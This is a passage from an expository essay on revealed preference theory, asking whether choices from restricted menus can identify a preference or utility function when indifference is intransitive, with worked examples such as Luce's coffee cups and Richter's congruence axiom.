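# Can choices from restricted menus identify a utility function when indifference is not transitive?

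## Choices, menus and preferences with intransitive indifference

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. Their evidence is a record of the menus, or sets of options, that someone faced and what that person chose from each. From this record they infer a preference, which ranks the options from better to worse, and often a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

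Such records are rarely complete. Ten goods form 1,023 possible menus, and a shopper's receipts cover only the few that prices and stock allowed. To infer a preference from a partial record, most of the theory assumes that the preference is a weak order, meaning that the shopper can compare any two options and that both "better than" and "equally good as" are transitive. Critics have questioned the transitivity of "equally good as", or indifference, since the 1930s.

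### The cups of coffee

The standard counterexample to transitive indifference comes from the mathematician R. Duncan Luce, who objected in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) that it presupposes a perfect ability to discriminate between utilities, which people lack. Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups of coffee numbered 0 to 400. Cup *i* contains sugar weighing (1 + *i*/100) times as much as one cube, so cup 0 holds one cube and cup 400 holds five. Neighbouring cups differ by a hundredth of a cube, which the drinker cannot taste. The drinker is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

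If indifference were transitive, the first two of these judgements would make cup 0 as good as cup 2, the third would make it as good as cup 3, and so on up to cup 400. But the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 400. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, compares the result to the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap.

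Three cups are enough to show that indifference is not transitive. Let cup k be the first cup in the row that the drinker likes less than cup 0. The drinker is indifferent between cup k − 1 and cup 0, and between cup k − 1 and cup k, but prefers cup 0 to cup k.

Luce was formalising an older argument. Aggio (2025), in *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*, traces it to the English economist W. E. Armstrong, who in 1939 described someone replacing cheese with bread in steps too small to matter and ending up with a combination clearly better or worse than the first. Armstrong took the idea from experimental psychology, where the just noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, make the same point against the usual assumption of weak orders, which implies virtually perfect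 powers of discrimination.

Aggio recounts two objections to the argument. In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards complained that a just noticeable difference is a statistical notion. A taster detects a given difference in sugar on some share of trials, so indifference has no sharp boundary. Luce accepted this and presented his theory as a non-statistical analogue of the psychologists' concept. The theory is therefore an idealisation, and a record of repeated choices may not fit it exactly.

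Tapas Majumdar argued in 1957 that Armstrong and the textbook theory meant different things by indifference. In the textbook sense, due to John Hicks and Roy Allen, a person is indifferent between two bundles when a gain in one good exactly compensates for a loss in another, and this relation is transitive. In Armstrong's sense, a person is indifferent between two bundles when they are too close to tell apart. Armstrong replied that a person could not distinguish an exactly compensating bundle from its near neighbours. The reply seems right for an observer who sees only choices, since exact compensation that the chooser cannot detect will not show up in those choices.

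### Preference relations

A preference relation specifies, for any options *x* and *y*, whether *x* is at least as good as *y*. Its strict part, written *x* ≻ *y*, holds when *x* is at least as good as *y* but not the reverse. Indifference, written *x* ∼ *y*, holds when each is at least as good as the other. If neither is, *x* and *y* are non-comparable.

A preference is complete if any two different options are comparable. Someone who ranks *a* above *b* but has no view on how *c* compares with either has an incomplete preference. Theorists usually add reflexivity, the formality that every option is at least as good as itself.

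The remaining conditions concern coherence, and Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2001), in *Rationalizability of Choice Functions on General Domains Without Full Transitivity*, set them out in decreasing order of strength. Transitivity requires that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Quasi-transitivity asks this only of the strict part: if *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *x* ≻ *z*. Acyclicity asks less again, namely that no chain of strict preferences leads back to a better option than the one it started from. Four complete preferences over three options show the differences:

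| Preference | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Acyclical |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *a* ≻ *c* | yes | yes | yes |
| *a* ∼ *b*, *b* ∼ *c*, *a* ≻ *c* | no | yes | yes |
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *a* ∼ *c* | no | no | yes |
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *c* ≻ *a* | no | no | no |

The preference with *a* ∼ *b*, *b* ∼ *c* and *a* ≻ *c* is the three-cup case. It is quasi-transitive because it contains only one strict preference, and quasi-transitivity restricts only preferences with *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z*. Limited discrimination would be unlikely to produce the pattern *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *a* ∼ *c* along a single scale such as sweetness, because a drinker who notices two differences in the same direction should also notice the larger difference they add up to.

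Luce's class of preferences, the semiorders, is narrower than the quasi-transitive ones. In Suzuki's version, a semiorder's strict part never ranks an option above itself and meets two conditions on any four options. First, if *w* ≻ *x* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *w* ≻ *z* or *y* ≻ *x*. Second, if *w* ≻ *x* and *x* ≻ *y*, then any further option *z* is worse than *w* or better than *y*. A person who prefers one coffee to another and one tea to another, but is indifferent between any coffee and any tea, has a quasi-transitive preference that breaks the first condition. With only three options, every complete quasi-transitive preference meets both conditions and is therefore a semiorder.

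Economists have studied quasi-transitivity extensively since a 1969 paper by Amartya Sen. A known weakness is the money pump, which Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023) discuss in *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*. A person with the three-cup preference who holds *a* will swap it for *b*, and then *b* for *c*, because each swap is between equally good options. The person will then pay a little to get *a* back. Ruling out every such loop requires that no cycle of "at least as good as" contain a strict preference. For complete and reflexive preferences, that requirement is equivalent to full transitivity, so anyone with intransitive indifference of this kind is vulnerable to the pump. Even if the pump makes such preferences irrational, people may still have them, and an observer has to work with the preferences people have.

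### Choice functions and what it takes to rationalise them

A choice function *C* assigns to each observed menu *S* the nonempty set *C*(*S*) of options that the chooser finds acceptable from that menu. The collection of observed menus can be arbitrary. If it includes every menu of one or two options, it is a base domain. The observed choices define the direct revealed preference relation: *x* is directly revealed at least as good as *y* if the chooser found *x* acceptable in some observed menu containing *y*.

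A preference rationalises a choice function if, in every observed menu, the acceptable options are exactly the best ones according to that preference. "Best" can mean greatest or maximal. An option is a greatest element of a menu if it is at least as good as everything in the menu, and a maximal element if nothing in the menu is strictly better. The two meanings coincide when the preference is complete and reflexive. They can differ when it is incomplete, because an option that the person cannot compare with the others in the menu is maximal but not greatest.

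An example from Bossert and colleagues in their 2001 paper, with the options relabelled, will serve throughout:

- from {*a*, *b*}, both *a* and *b* are acceptable;
- from {*b*, *c*}, both *b* and *c* are acceptable;
- from {*a*, *c*}, only *a* is acceptable.

The observed menus are these three pairs and the three single options, but not {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The three-cup preference, *a* ∼ *b*, *b* ∼ *c*, *a* ≻ *c*, rationalises the observed choices. No transitive preference can do so if the acceptable options must be the greatest elements of each menu. Since *c* is acceptable from {*b*, *c*}, it must be at least as good as *b*, and since *b* is acceptable from {*a*, *b*}, it must be at least as good as *a*. Transitivity would then make *c* at least as good as *a*, so *c* would be acceptable from {*a*, *c*}, but it is not.

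Bossert and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, rationalise the same record by a relation that contains only the judgement *a* ≻ *c* and leaves *b* non-comparable with both. Both options are maximal in {*a*, *b*} and in {*b*, *c*}, because neither is strictly better than the other. On this reading, the person accepts either *b* or *c* because they lack a comparison between the two, not because they judge them equally good. This ambiguity is general, because the 2001 paper by Bossert and colleagues proves that a complete, reflexive, quasi-transitive preference rationalises a choice function exactly when some transitive relation, which may be incomplete, rationalises it through maximal elements. Removing the indifferences from the quasi-transitive preference leaves its strict part, which is transitive and has the same maximal elements in every menu.

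Choices of this kind therefore cannot distinguish indifference from non-comparability, so reading them as evidence of indifference presupposes completeness. We assume completeness from here on unless otherwise stated. Under this assumption, greatest and maximal elements are the same.

Quasi-transitivity is also necessary and sufficient for path independence, which means that splitting a menu into parts, choosing the best options from each and then choosing among those gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. The preference *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *a* ∼ *c* is not quasi-transitive, and it violates path independence. From all three options, the person accepts only *a*. But if the person first chooses *a* over *b* and then compares *a* with *c*, both *a* and *c* are acceptable. With the three-cup preference, every way of splitting the menu ends with *a* and *b*.

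### Gaps and errors in the record

The choice function in the running example is cleaner than most real evidence, and it can fall short in three different ways.

Some menus never come up. Early revealed preference theory covered only budget sets, which contain every bundle that a consumer can afford at given prices. Later theorists simplified this by assuming that the record covers all finite menus, or at least all pairs and triples. Bossert and colleagues remark in the 2001 paper that some may think this simplification gives up too much, and they work with base domains and arbitrary collections of menus instead. Missing menus leave the record incomplete but still accurate. If {*a*, *c*} were missing from the running example, for instance, an observer could not tell the three-cup preference from indifference among all three options.

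Another difficulty arises when the observer sees only one pick from a menu with several acceptable options. A choice function lists both *a* and *b* for the menu {*a*, *b*}, but a customer takes one cup. Suppose the customer has the three-cup preference, breaks ties arbitrarily and chooses once from each pair. The pick from {*a*, *c*} is always *a*, but either option can be picked from each of the other two menus, so there are four possible records. An observer who treats every pick as a strict preference will read three of them as the strict rankings *a* over *b* over *c*, *a* over *c* over *b*, and *b* over *a* over *c*. In the fourth, the customer takes *b* from {*a*, *b*}, *c* from {*b*, *c*} and *a* from {*a*, *c*}. The observer then finds a cycle and may conclude that the customer is inconsistent, even though the underlying preference is coherent.

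The observer can also be wrong about what was on the menu. Suppose *a* had sold out, or the customer never noticed it, and the observer records that the customer chose *c* from {*a*, *c*}. The observer would then infer that *c* is at least as good as *a*, when the customer actually prefers *a*. Collecting more menus helps with gaps, and observing the same menu many times may help with ties, but neither corrects a repeated mistake about which options the chooser was choosing from.

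### Preference, order and scale

How much information the record of choices must contain depends on what the observer wants to learn. The most modest goal is to learn the preference relation, which specifies, for each pair of options, which is better or whether they are equally good.

Suzuki distinguishes two problems in assigning numbers to things. The representation problem is whether any assignment reproduces the relation, and the uniqueness problem is which other assignments would also reproduce it. A utility function *u* ordinarily represents a preference if *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). By a theorem of Georg Cantor, such a function exists for a finite or countable set of options if and only if the preference is a weak order. The three-cup preference is not a weak order, so no such function represents it. Indifference between *a* and *b* and between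 *b* and *c* would require *u*(*a*) = *u*(*b*) = *u*(*c*), but *a* is better than *c*. A utility function for such a preference needs a different rule for inferring preferences from the numbers, such as a margin that a difference in utility must exceed before it counts.

Where a utility function exists, it may be unique in a weaker or a stronger sense. It is ordinally unique if only its ranking is fixed, so the values 3, 2, 1 for *a*, *b*, *c* carry the same information as 100, 2, 1. It is cardinally unique if the only permitted changes are multiplying all the values by one positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve the ratios between utility differences. Under cardinal utility, the two sets of values therefore describe the person's preferences differently, because the step from *c* to *b* is as large as the step from *b* to *a* in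 the first set but 98 times smaller in the second.

Armstrong proposed a cardinal utility index, one whose differences stand in definite ratios to one another. Aggio reports that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, another economist who had written on thresholds, objected that intransitive indifference does not imply cardinal utility. Armstrong replied that he had never deduced cardinal utility from intransitive indifference and had chosen his function to fit other empirical facts as well.

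Economists of the 1930s also argued over whether a person who can only order utility differences, judging one improvement larger than another, must have a cardinal utility function. Basu (1982) showed in *Determinateness of the Utility Function* that this inference was valid in the framework of the thirties because its users tacitly assumed an unrestricted domain. In modern choice theory it holds for continuous utility functions on a connected space, roughly one without gaps, but fails in general. For example, three options *c*, *b* and *a* could have utilities 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 10 and 11. Both assignments make the step from *c* to *b* larger than the step from *b* to *a*, but it is twice as large in the first and ten times as large in the second.

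Suppose someone has a complete and quasi-transitive preference, and an observer knows their choices from some menus but not all. The preferences that fit those choices equally well form the identified set, and each kind of utility function has a corresponding set of functions that fit. The question is whether the choices narrow these sets to a single preference and to a utility function that is unique up to order or up to scale and origin. If they do not, the further question is what else the observer would have to assume.

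## The classical view that consistent choices reveal a preference

In the classical view, choices identify a preference if they are consistent enough. Economists developed this view between 1938 and 1971, first for shoppers facing prices and then for menus of any kind. They assumed that the preference is a weak order, which makes indifference transitive.

### Samuelson's weak axiom

Nineteenth-century economists often treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. Later economists dropped one assumption about it after another, including that it could be measured on a cardinal scale. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to drop the rest. He wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase that Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura quote in *Consistent Rationalizability* (2002). Samuelson replaced the concept with three postulates about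 demand. Wong's *New theory* quotes his claim, made later that year, that these postulates yielded all the elements of the previous analysis.

Border (2012) points out in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* that nobody can observe a preference directly, so he takes "I prefer *x* to *y*" to mean that the speaker will choose *x* when offered both. If neuroscientists claimed to measure the utility of his activities and their measure did not predict his choices, he would conclude that they had measured something other than preference. He concedes that choices may reveal what people want rather than what gives them pleasure, in which case giving people what they want may not make them better off. This is a reason to be cautious when using revealed preferences to judge policies, but it does not prevent an observer from inferring them.

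Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, defends a more cautious version. He derives "she chose *x* over *y*, so she prefers *x*" from a model in which people choose the best available option, rather than treating it as true by definition. Data can contradict that model. This version seems the stronger of the two because it is compatible with people sometimes choosing against their preferences, as Amartya Sen argued they do. The model is wrong about those choices.

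Samuelson's weak axiom is the simplest test of the model. Suppose that on Monday a loaf of bread costs 2 and a pint of milk costs 1. A shopper buys four loaves and one pint for 9, when one loaf and four pints would have cost 6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one loaf and four pints, again for 9, although Monday's bundle would have cost only 6. The shopper has chosen each bundle when the other was affordable, which the axiom rules out. If tastes stayed the same, no preference with a single best bundle in each budget can account for both purchases.

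The weak axiom rules out such reversals. If a person accepts *x* and rejects *y* from some menu, they never accept *y* from a menu that contains *x*. A shopper who bought seven loaves and one pint on Tuesday, also for 9, would satisfy the axiom. Monday's bundle was affordable on Tuesday, so the shopper has revealed a preference for Tuesday's. But Tuesday's bundle would have cost 15 on Monday, which was unaffordable, so the shopper did not reject it then.

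The axiom requires only that choices be consistent, whatever people want. Border imagines someone who fears odd numbers and prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person's choices are rational in the technical sense, even though they look strange.

### Houthakker's chains

The weak axiom compares two options at a time, and some inconsistencies involve more. Suppose a canteen offers two dishes a day, and a diner makes these choices:

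- soup from {soup, salad};
- salad from {salad, pasta};
- pasta from {pasta, curry};
- curry from {curry, soup}.

No two dishes appear together more than once, so the diner cannot violate the weak axiom. Nor does it help to look at the dishes three at a time, because a ranking fits the choices among any three of them:

| Dishes compared | Observed choices among them | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
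| soup, salad, pasta | soup over salad, salad over pasta | soup, salad, pasta |
| salad, pasta, curry | salad over pasta, pasta over curry | salad, pasta, curry |
| pasta, curry, soup | pasta over curry, curry over soup | pasta, curry, soup |
| curry, soup, salad | curry over soup, soup over salad | curry, soup, salad |

The four choices together form a cycle, though any three of them are consistent. A transitive preference that matched all four would have to rank soup above salad, salad above pasta, and pasta above curry, and therefore soup above curry, but it would also have to rank curry above soup. The same construction works with any larger number of dishes, so no test limited to a fixed number of options will catch every inconsistency.

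Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with a condition on chains of purchases. Suppose a shopper buys a sequence of bundles, each at its own prices, and could have afforded the next bundle each time. If the sequence contains at least two different bundles, the first must have been too expensive when the shopper bought the last. Although this research programme began as a way of avoiding utility, Houthakker showed that a demand function comes from maximising a utility function if it meets this condition and is smooth enough.

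Samuelson called Houthakker's condition the strong axiom. The weak axiom implies it when consumers choose among only two goods, but not when there are three or more. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) credits Matzkin and Richter (1991) and Lee and Wong (2005) with showing that a finite record of choices satisfies the strong axiom exactly when the choices maximise some well-behaved utility function that gives the consumer a single best bundle at each set of prices.

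The exact wording of the axiom matters when more than one option can be acceptable. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, which reprints his 1970s papers on the subject, Suzumura (2006) distinguishes two versions. Both concern loops, in which each option is directly revealed at least as good as the next, and the last at least as good as the first. Houthakker's version forbids a loop if the person rejected the next option at even one link. The version usually called the strong axiom forbids a loop only if the person did so at every link, or at every link but one.

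In the coffee example, the drinker's choices make a loop from *a* to *c* to *b* and back to *a*, with a rejection only at the first link, where the drinker accepts *a* and rejects *c*. These choices therefore satisfy the strong axiom but violate Houthakker's version. No weak order rationalises them, so the strong axiom does not guarantee a weak order. Suzumura proves that Houthakker's version is necessary and sufficient for a weak order, while the strong axiom guarantees only a complete and acyclical preference.

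### When pairs and triples are enough

In 1959 Kenneth Arrow suggested that the theory would be much simpler if it covered choices from all finite menus, not just from budget sets. He showed that the weak axiom is then necessary and sufficient for a weak order to rationalise the choices, and the strong axiom adds nothing. Sen pointed out in 1971 that the result holds as long as the menus include all pairs and triples.

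*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Wakker, 1989) gives a short proof that shows what the three-option menus contribute. Suppose *x* is directly revealed at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, and consider the menu {*x*, *y*, *z*}, from which the person must accept something. If *z* is acceptable, the weak axiom makes *y* acceptable too, because the person has already accepted *y* with *z* available. If *y* is acceptable, *x* is acceptable for the same reason. So *x* is acceptable in every case, and is therefore directly revealed at least as good as *z*. Repeating this step reduces a chain of any length to a single direct comparison, so any inconsistency along a chain becomes a conflict between two options that the weak axiom forbids. The two-option menus ensure that every two options are observed together at least once.

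Suppose the canteen also served three dishes at a time. From soup, salad and pasta, the diner can choose only soup without breaking the weak axiom, so soup is now revealed better than pasta. From soup, pasta and curry, every choice breaks the axiom. Choosing soup contradicts the earlier choice of curry over soup, choosing curry contradicts pasta over curry, and choosing pasta contradicts soup over pasta. The coffee drinker also breaks the axiom when offered all three cups, because he accepts *b* and rejects *c* from that menu but accepts both from {*b*, *c*}.

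Arrow and Sen's result requires the observer to see choices from every pair and triple of options. Ten options form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the observer needs 165 menus, far fewer than all 1,023. But the number grows with the cube of the number of options. A shop with a thousand products would have to offer its customer more than 166 million pairs and triples. For each one, the observer must also learn every option the customer would have accepted.

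Sen defended the assumption that the axioms hold for all finite menus by asking why anyone should expect them to hold only for budget sets. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had already remarked that the axioms appeal to intuition because we imagine choices between two things, which has nothing to do with the shape of a budget. Suzumura agrees that there is no convincing reason to restrict the theory to budgets. But he sees no particular reason to require it to cover all finite menus either, and he thinks that this is a rather strong assumption to make for the sake of a neat result.

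Sen's argument gives reason to think that a person who obeys the weak axiom on some menus would obey it on the others. If so, an observer who saw only the diner's four choices could conclude that this diner would break the axiom somewhere. But the observer could not use the argument to work out what a person would choose from a menu that was never offered.

### Richter's theorem for arbitrary menus

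In *Revealed Preference Theory*, Marcel Richter (1966) found a condition under which some weak order rationalises the observed choices, whatever menus they were made from. Border favours results of this kind because researchers rarely get to choose their data.

Richter's congruence axiom also uses chains. An option *x* is indirectly revealed at least as good as *y* if a chain of direct revelations leads from *x* to *y*. The axiom requires that if *x* is indirectly revealed at least as good as *y*, and *y* is acceptable from an observed menu that contains *x*, then *x* is acceptable from that menu too. Richter proved that a weak order rationalises a choice function if and only if the function satisfies congruence. Houthakker's condition, in the version that Suzumura states for menus, is equivalent to congruence.

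Congruence is necessary for a weak order to rationalise the choices. Under such an order, each option in a chain from *x* to *y* is at least as good as the next, so *x* is at least as good as *y* by transitivity. If *y* is among the best options in a menu that contains *x*, then *x* must be too.

Proving that congruence is sufficient requires constructing a weak order from the choices, which takes four steps. For example, a customer might choose tea from {tea, coffee} and from {tea, juice}, coffee from {coffee, water}, and juice from {juice, water}.

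1. **Collect the direct revelations.** Tea is revealed at least as good as coffee and juice, and each of these at least as good as water. Every drink also counts as at least as good as itself.

2. **Close the relation under transitivity.** Whenever a chain leads from one option to another, add a direct link between them. Here this puts tea above water, although no menu offered both. The danger is that a new link might run from a rejected option back to the option that the customer chose instead, and so turn a strict preference into indifference. Congruence prevents this. If the customer accepted *x* and rejected *y* from a menu, and a chain led from *y* to *x*, then *y* would have been acceptable from that menu.

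3. **Extend the relation to a complete ordering.** The closed relation may leave some options unconnected, as it does coffee and juice. The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every transitive relation without indifference has a complete and transitive extension that is also without indifference. An extension, as Bossert and Suzumura (2007) define it in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, keeps every comparison in the original relation and keeps the strict ones strict. A corollary covers relations that contain indifference.

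4. **Check that the ordering reproduces the choices.** If *x* is acceptable from an observed menu, it is directly revealed at least as good as everything in the menu, and the extension preserves these comparisons. So *x* is among the best options by the new ordering. If *x* is not acceptable, the customer accepted some other option *y* and rejected *x*. The ordering then puts *y* strictly above *x*, so *x* is not among the best.

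In his version of the third step, the extension, Wakker draws an arrow from each option to every option it is revealed at least as good as. He then picks two options with no path between them in either direction, adds an arrow from one to the other, and repeats this until every two options are connected. A new arrow cannot complete a loop, because there was no path back. With finitely many options, the process ends. With infinitely many, the proof relies on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that an ordering exists without giving a way to construct it.

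Suzumura later showed that a relation has an extension to an ordering exactly when no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The same condition rules out the money pump. Bossert and colleagues note in the 2002 paper that no weaker condition is enough to guarantee such an extension. The coffee drinker's preference violates the condition, so the third step cannot be carried out in that case.

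The theorem also assumes that the observer sees every acceptable option in a menu. Dean points out that if the observer sees only a single pick and asks only that it be among the best, no record could count against the model, because a person who is indifferent between everything could have made any picks. One remedy is to rule out indifference, which reduces congruence to the absence of cycles. Border suggests that in a laboratory, the experimenter can ask people to eliminate the options they have not chosen and treat whatever is left as the choice. Shopping receipts and ballots do not provide that information. For purchases at known prices, Sydney Afriat's theorem makes the model testable again by assuming that people always want a little more of something.

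### Existence without uniqueness

Richter's theorem shows that at least one weak order fits the choices, but not that only one does. Several orderings can arise at the third step, where the proof adds what Wakker calls "artificial" links, which do not come from the choices.

In the drinks example, the observed choices don't determine how coffee ranks against juice. One extension ranks the drinks tea, coffee, juice, water, and another ranks them tea, juice, coffee, water. Both reproduce all four observed choices, but they make opposite predictions for the menu {coffee, juice}. A third extension ranks coffee and juice equally. The four choices rule out 72 of the 75 weak orders on four options, and the remaining three form the identified set.

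The proof also shows that the choices identify a unique weak order exactly when a chain of revealed preferences connects every two options. Any weak order that rationalises the choices must contain the closed relation and preserve its strict comparisons. If the closed relation connects every two options, it is the only weak order that fits. If it leaves two options unconnected, the observer can add a link in either direction, so at least two weak orders fit.

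Observing all pairs removes this freedom. If the customer also chooses coffee from {coffee, juice}, only the ranking tea, coffee, juice, water remains. The general result follows from two lemmas that Bossert and colleagues prove in the 2001 paper. First, any preference that rationalises a choice function must contain every direct revelation. Second, if the observed menus form a base domain, the preference must also keep every strict revelation strict. Since every pair has been on offer, these revelations determine every comparison. The argument does not use transitivity, so a base domain identifies any complete preference that rationalises the choices.

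With transitivity, the observer often needs much less data. If someone chooses *x* over *y* and accepts both *y* and *z* from {*y*, *z*}, a weak order must put *x* above *z*, even if {*x*, *z*} never comes up. Suzumura uses this record to show that, without transitivity, a relation that makes *x* and *z* equally good also fits these choices. Nine pairs can be enough to identify a weak order on ten options, if they are the pairs of neighbours in the ranking. An experimenter does not know in advance which pairs those are, but one who can choose each pair based on the previous answers needs at most 22 comparisons, instead of all 45, to find a strict ranking of ten options.

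The strongest point in favour of the classical view is that we can infer from a few well-chosen observations how a person would compare options we have never seen them choose between, and later choices can test these predictions. The predictions depend on transitive indifference wherever the chain of comparisons behind them includes options that the person finds equally good.

### From an ordering to a utility function

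Once the observer has a weak order on finitely many options, each option's utility can be the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the ranking is tea, coffee, juice, water, the utilities are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Cantor's theorem shows that a utility function also exists for countably infinite sets, although counting options may no longer produce one.

Uncountable sets of alternatives are hard to avoid. Dean notes that two prizes are enough to form uncountably many lotteries, since the probability of winning the better prize can be any number between 0 and 1. Bundles of perfectly divisible goods also form an uncountable set. A weak order on an uncountable set may have no real-valued utility function that represents it.

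The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference. Suppose someone always prefers the bundle with more bread, however little more, and considers milk only when the amounts of bread are equal. This preference is complete and transitive. If it had a utility function, then for each amount of bread, the bundle with one pint of milk would have a higher utility than the bundle with none. The intervals between these pairs of utilities could not overlap, because every bundle with more bread has a higher utility than every bundle with less. Each interval would contain a rational number, so there would be a different rational number for each amount of bread. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many amounts of bread and only countably many rational numbers.

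A weak order can be represented by a utility function exactly when there is a countable set of options such that, whenever *x* ≻ *y*, some option *z* in the set is at least as good as *y*, and *x* is at least as good as *z*. Lotteries over two prizes meet this condition if the person always prefers a higher chance of the better prize, because the lotteries with rational probabilities form such a set. Lexicographic preferences over bread and milk do not meet it. Richter's theorem guarantees only a weak order, so an observer who wants a utility function on an uncountable set has to assume something more.

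Even when a utility function exists, choices from these menus determine only how it ranks the options. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as cubing every value, keeps the same options highest in each menu and so predicts the same choices. Conversely, if *u* and *v* represent the same weak order, they rank every pair of options the same way, including ties, so a strictly increasing function turns the values of *u* into those of *v*. Utility is therefore ordinally unique when the choices identify the weak order.

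When the observed choices do not determine the full ranking, utility is not even ordinally unique, as Dean observes for incomplete data. Before the customer chooses between coffee and juice, the utilities 4, 3, 2, 1 and 4, 2, 3, 1 for tea, coffee, juice and water both fit the customer's choices, and no increasing transformation turns one into the other. The choice of coffee from {coffee, juice} rules out the second set. But even choices from all 15 menus of the four drinks could not show how much better tea is than coffee for the customer.

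## Quasi-transitive preferences on restricted menus

As the previous section showed, transitivity lets an observer infer preferences between alternatives without seeing them compared. An observer who allows for intransitive indifference cannot make some of these inferences, so missing observations can leave more of the preference undetermined.

### What a missing menu costs

Suppose the record of the drinker's choices lacks {*a*, *c*}. The remaining pairs still show that *a* ∼ *b* and *b* ∼ *c*. Only one weak order fits them, in which all three cups are equally good. Three quasi-transitive preferences fit, because the drinker may prefer *a* to *c*, prefer *c* to *a*, or be indifferent between them. None of these contains more than one strict preference, so none can break quasi-transitivity. They lead to different choices from the menus that he has not faced:

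| Preference between *a* and *c* | Accepted from {*a*, *c*} | Accepted from {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
|---|---|---|
| *a* ≻ *c* | *a* | *a*, *b* |
| *a* ∼ *c* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| *c* ≻ *a* | *c* | *b*, *c* |

The drinker's choice from {*a*, *c*} would show directly how he ranks *a* and *c*, but his choice from {*a*, *b*, *c*} also reveals this. If he accepts only *a* and *b* from all three cups, he must prefer some cup to *c*. It cannot be *b*, because he accepts *c* when *b* is the only alternative, so it is *a*. Only the preference with *a* ≻ *c* now fits, although he has never faced *a* and *c* on their own. No weak order fits these three choices.

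The strict part of a complete quasi-transitive preference determines the rest, because the person is indifferent between any two options that it does not rank. There are therefore as many of these preferences as there are strict partial orders, which are transitive relations that never rank an option above itself. There are 19 strict partial orders on three options, and 13 of these are the strict parts of weak orders. The other six contain a single strict preference, as in the three-cup case. On four options there are 219, compared with 75 weak orders, and 183 of the 219 are semiorders. On ten options there are about 6.6 trillion, compared with about 102 million weak orders.

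Dropping the assumption that indifference is transitive allows many more candidate preferences, but the observed choices can rule out all the additional ones. In the drinks example, every choice was strict, and strict preference is still transitive, so the same three preferences remain.

A chain of choices that includes a tie supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose a customer chooses only tea from {tea, coffee} and accepts both coffee and juice from {coffee, juice}. A weak order would put tea above juice. Under a quasi-transitive preference, tea may be better than juice or equally good, but not worse. If juice were better than tea, it would also be better than coffee, and the customer would not have accepted coffee.

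Pairs are least informative when all the options are equally good. With ten such options, nine well-chosen pairs are enough to identify a weak order. Identifying a quasi-transitive preference takes all 45 pairs, because the person could strictly prefer either option in any pair the observer has not offered. Yet the observer would learn just as much from a single menu of all ten options, because the person would accept everything on it.

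Sometimes an observer can still infer indifference from other choices. Suppose someone prefers Colombian coffee to Brazilian and Assam tea to Darjeeling, but is indifferent between Colombian and Darjeeling and between Assam and Brazilian. If they preferred Colombian to Assam, they would also prefer Colombian to Darjeeling. If they preferred Assam to Colombian, they would also prefer Assam to Brazilian. Both contradict the observed indifference, so they must be indifferent between Colombian and Assam. A similar argument shows that they are indifferent between Brazilian and Darjeeling, so the four observed pairs determine their preferences over all six.

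Path independence, which the economist Charles Plott studied in 1973, allows a different kind of inference, from choices on smaller menus to the choice from their union. It requires that *C*(*S* ∪ *T*) = *C*(*C*(*S*) ∪ *C*(*T*)) for any menus *S* and *T*. Suppose a customer accepts tea and coffee from {tea, coffee, water}, juice from {juice, cola}, and tea and juice from {tea, coffee, juice}. If the customer has a quasi-transitive preference, they would accept exactly tea and juice from a menu of all five drinks. The observer can predict this without knowing whether water is worse than tea, coffee, or both.

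### When the record includes every pair

Bossert and colleagues found an exact test for base domains in their 2001 paper (journal version 2006). The test uses two conditions on the direct revelations. An option *x* is revealed strictly better than *y* if the person has accepted *x* from a menu containing *y* and has never accepted *y* from a menu containing *x*.

- **D-congruence:** if an option in an observed menu is directly revealed at least as good as everything in that menu, the person accepts it.
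- **Q-congruence:** if *x* is revealed strictly better than *y*, and *y* is revealed strictly better than *z*, the person never accepts *z* from a menu containing *x*.

On a base domain, a complete, reflexive and quasi-transitive preference rationalises the choices if and only if they satisfy both D-congruence and Q-congruence. A person who chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* from pairs satisfies D-congruence but violates Q-congruence. A person who accepts both options from every pair, but only *b* and *c* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}, violates D-congruence. The choices from pairs imply that neither *b* nor *c* is better than *a*, so no preference can rationalise rejecting *a*. These choices are nevertheless path independent, so path independence alone does not guarantee that a rationalising preference exists. Path independence is equivalent to quasi-transitivity only for choices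 that some complete preference rationalises.

The conditions are necessary. Suppose that a complete quasi-transitive preference rationalises the choices. It must agree with every direct revelation, so an option revealed at least as good as everything in a menu is among the best there, and the person accepts it. On a base domain, the preference must also agree with every strict revelation. If *x* is revealed strictly better than *y*, and *y* is revealed strictly better than *z*, then *x* ≻ *z* by quasi-transitivity, so *z* is never among the best when *x* is available.

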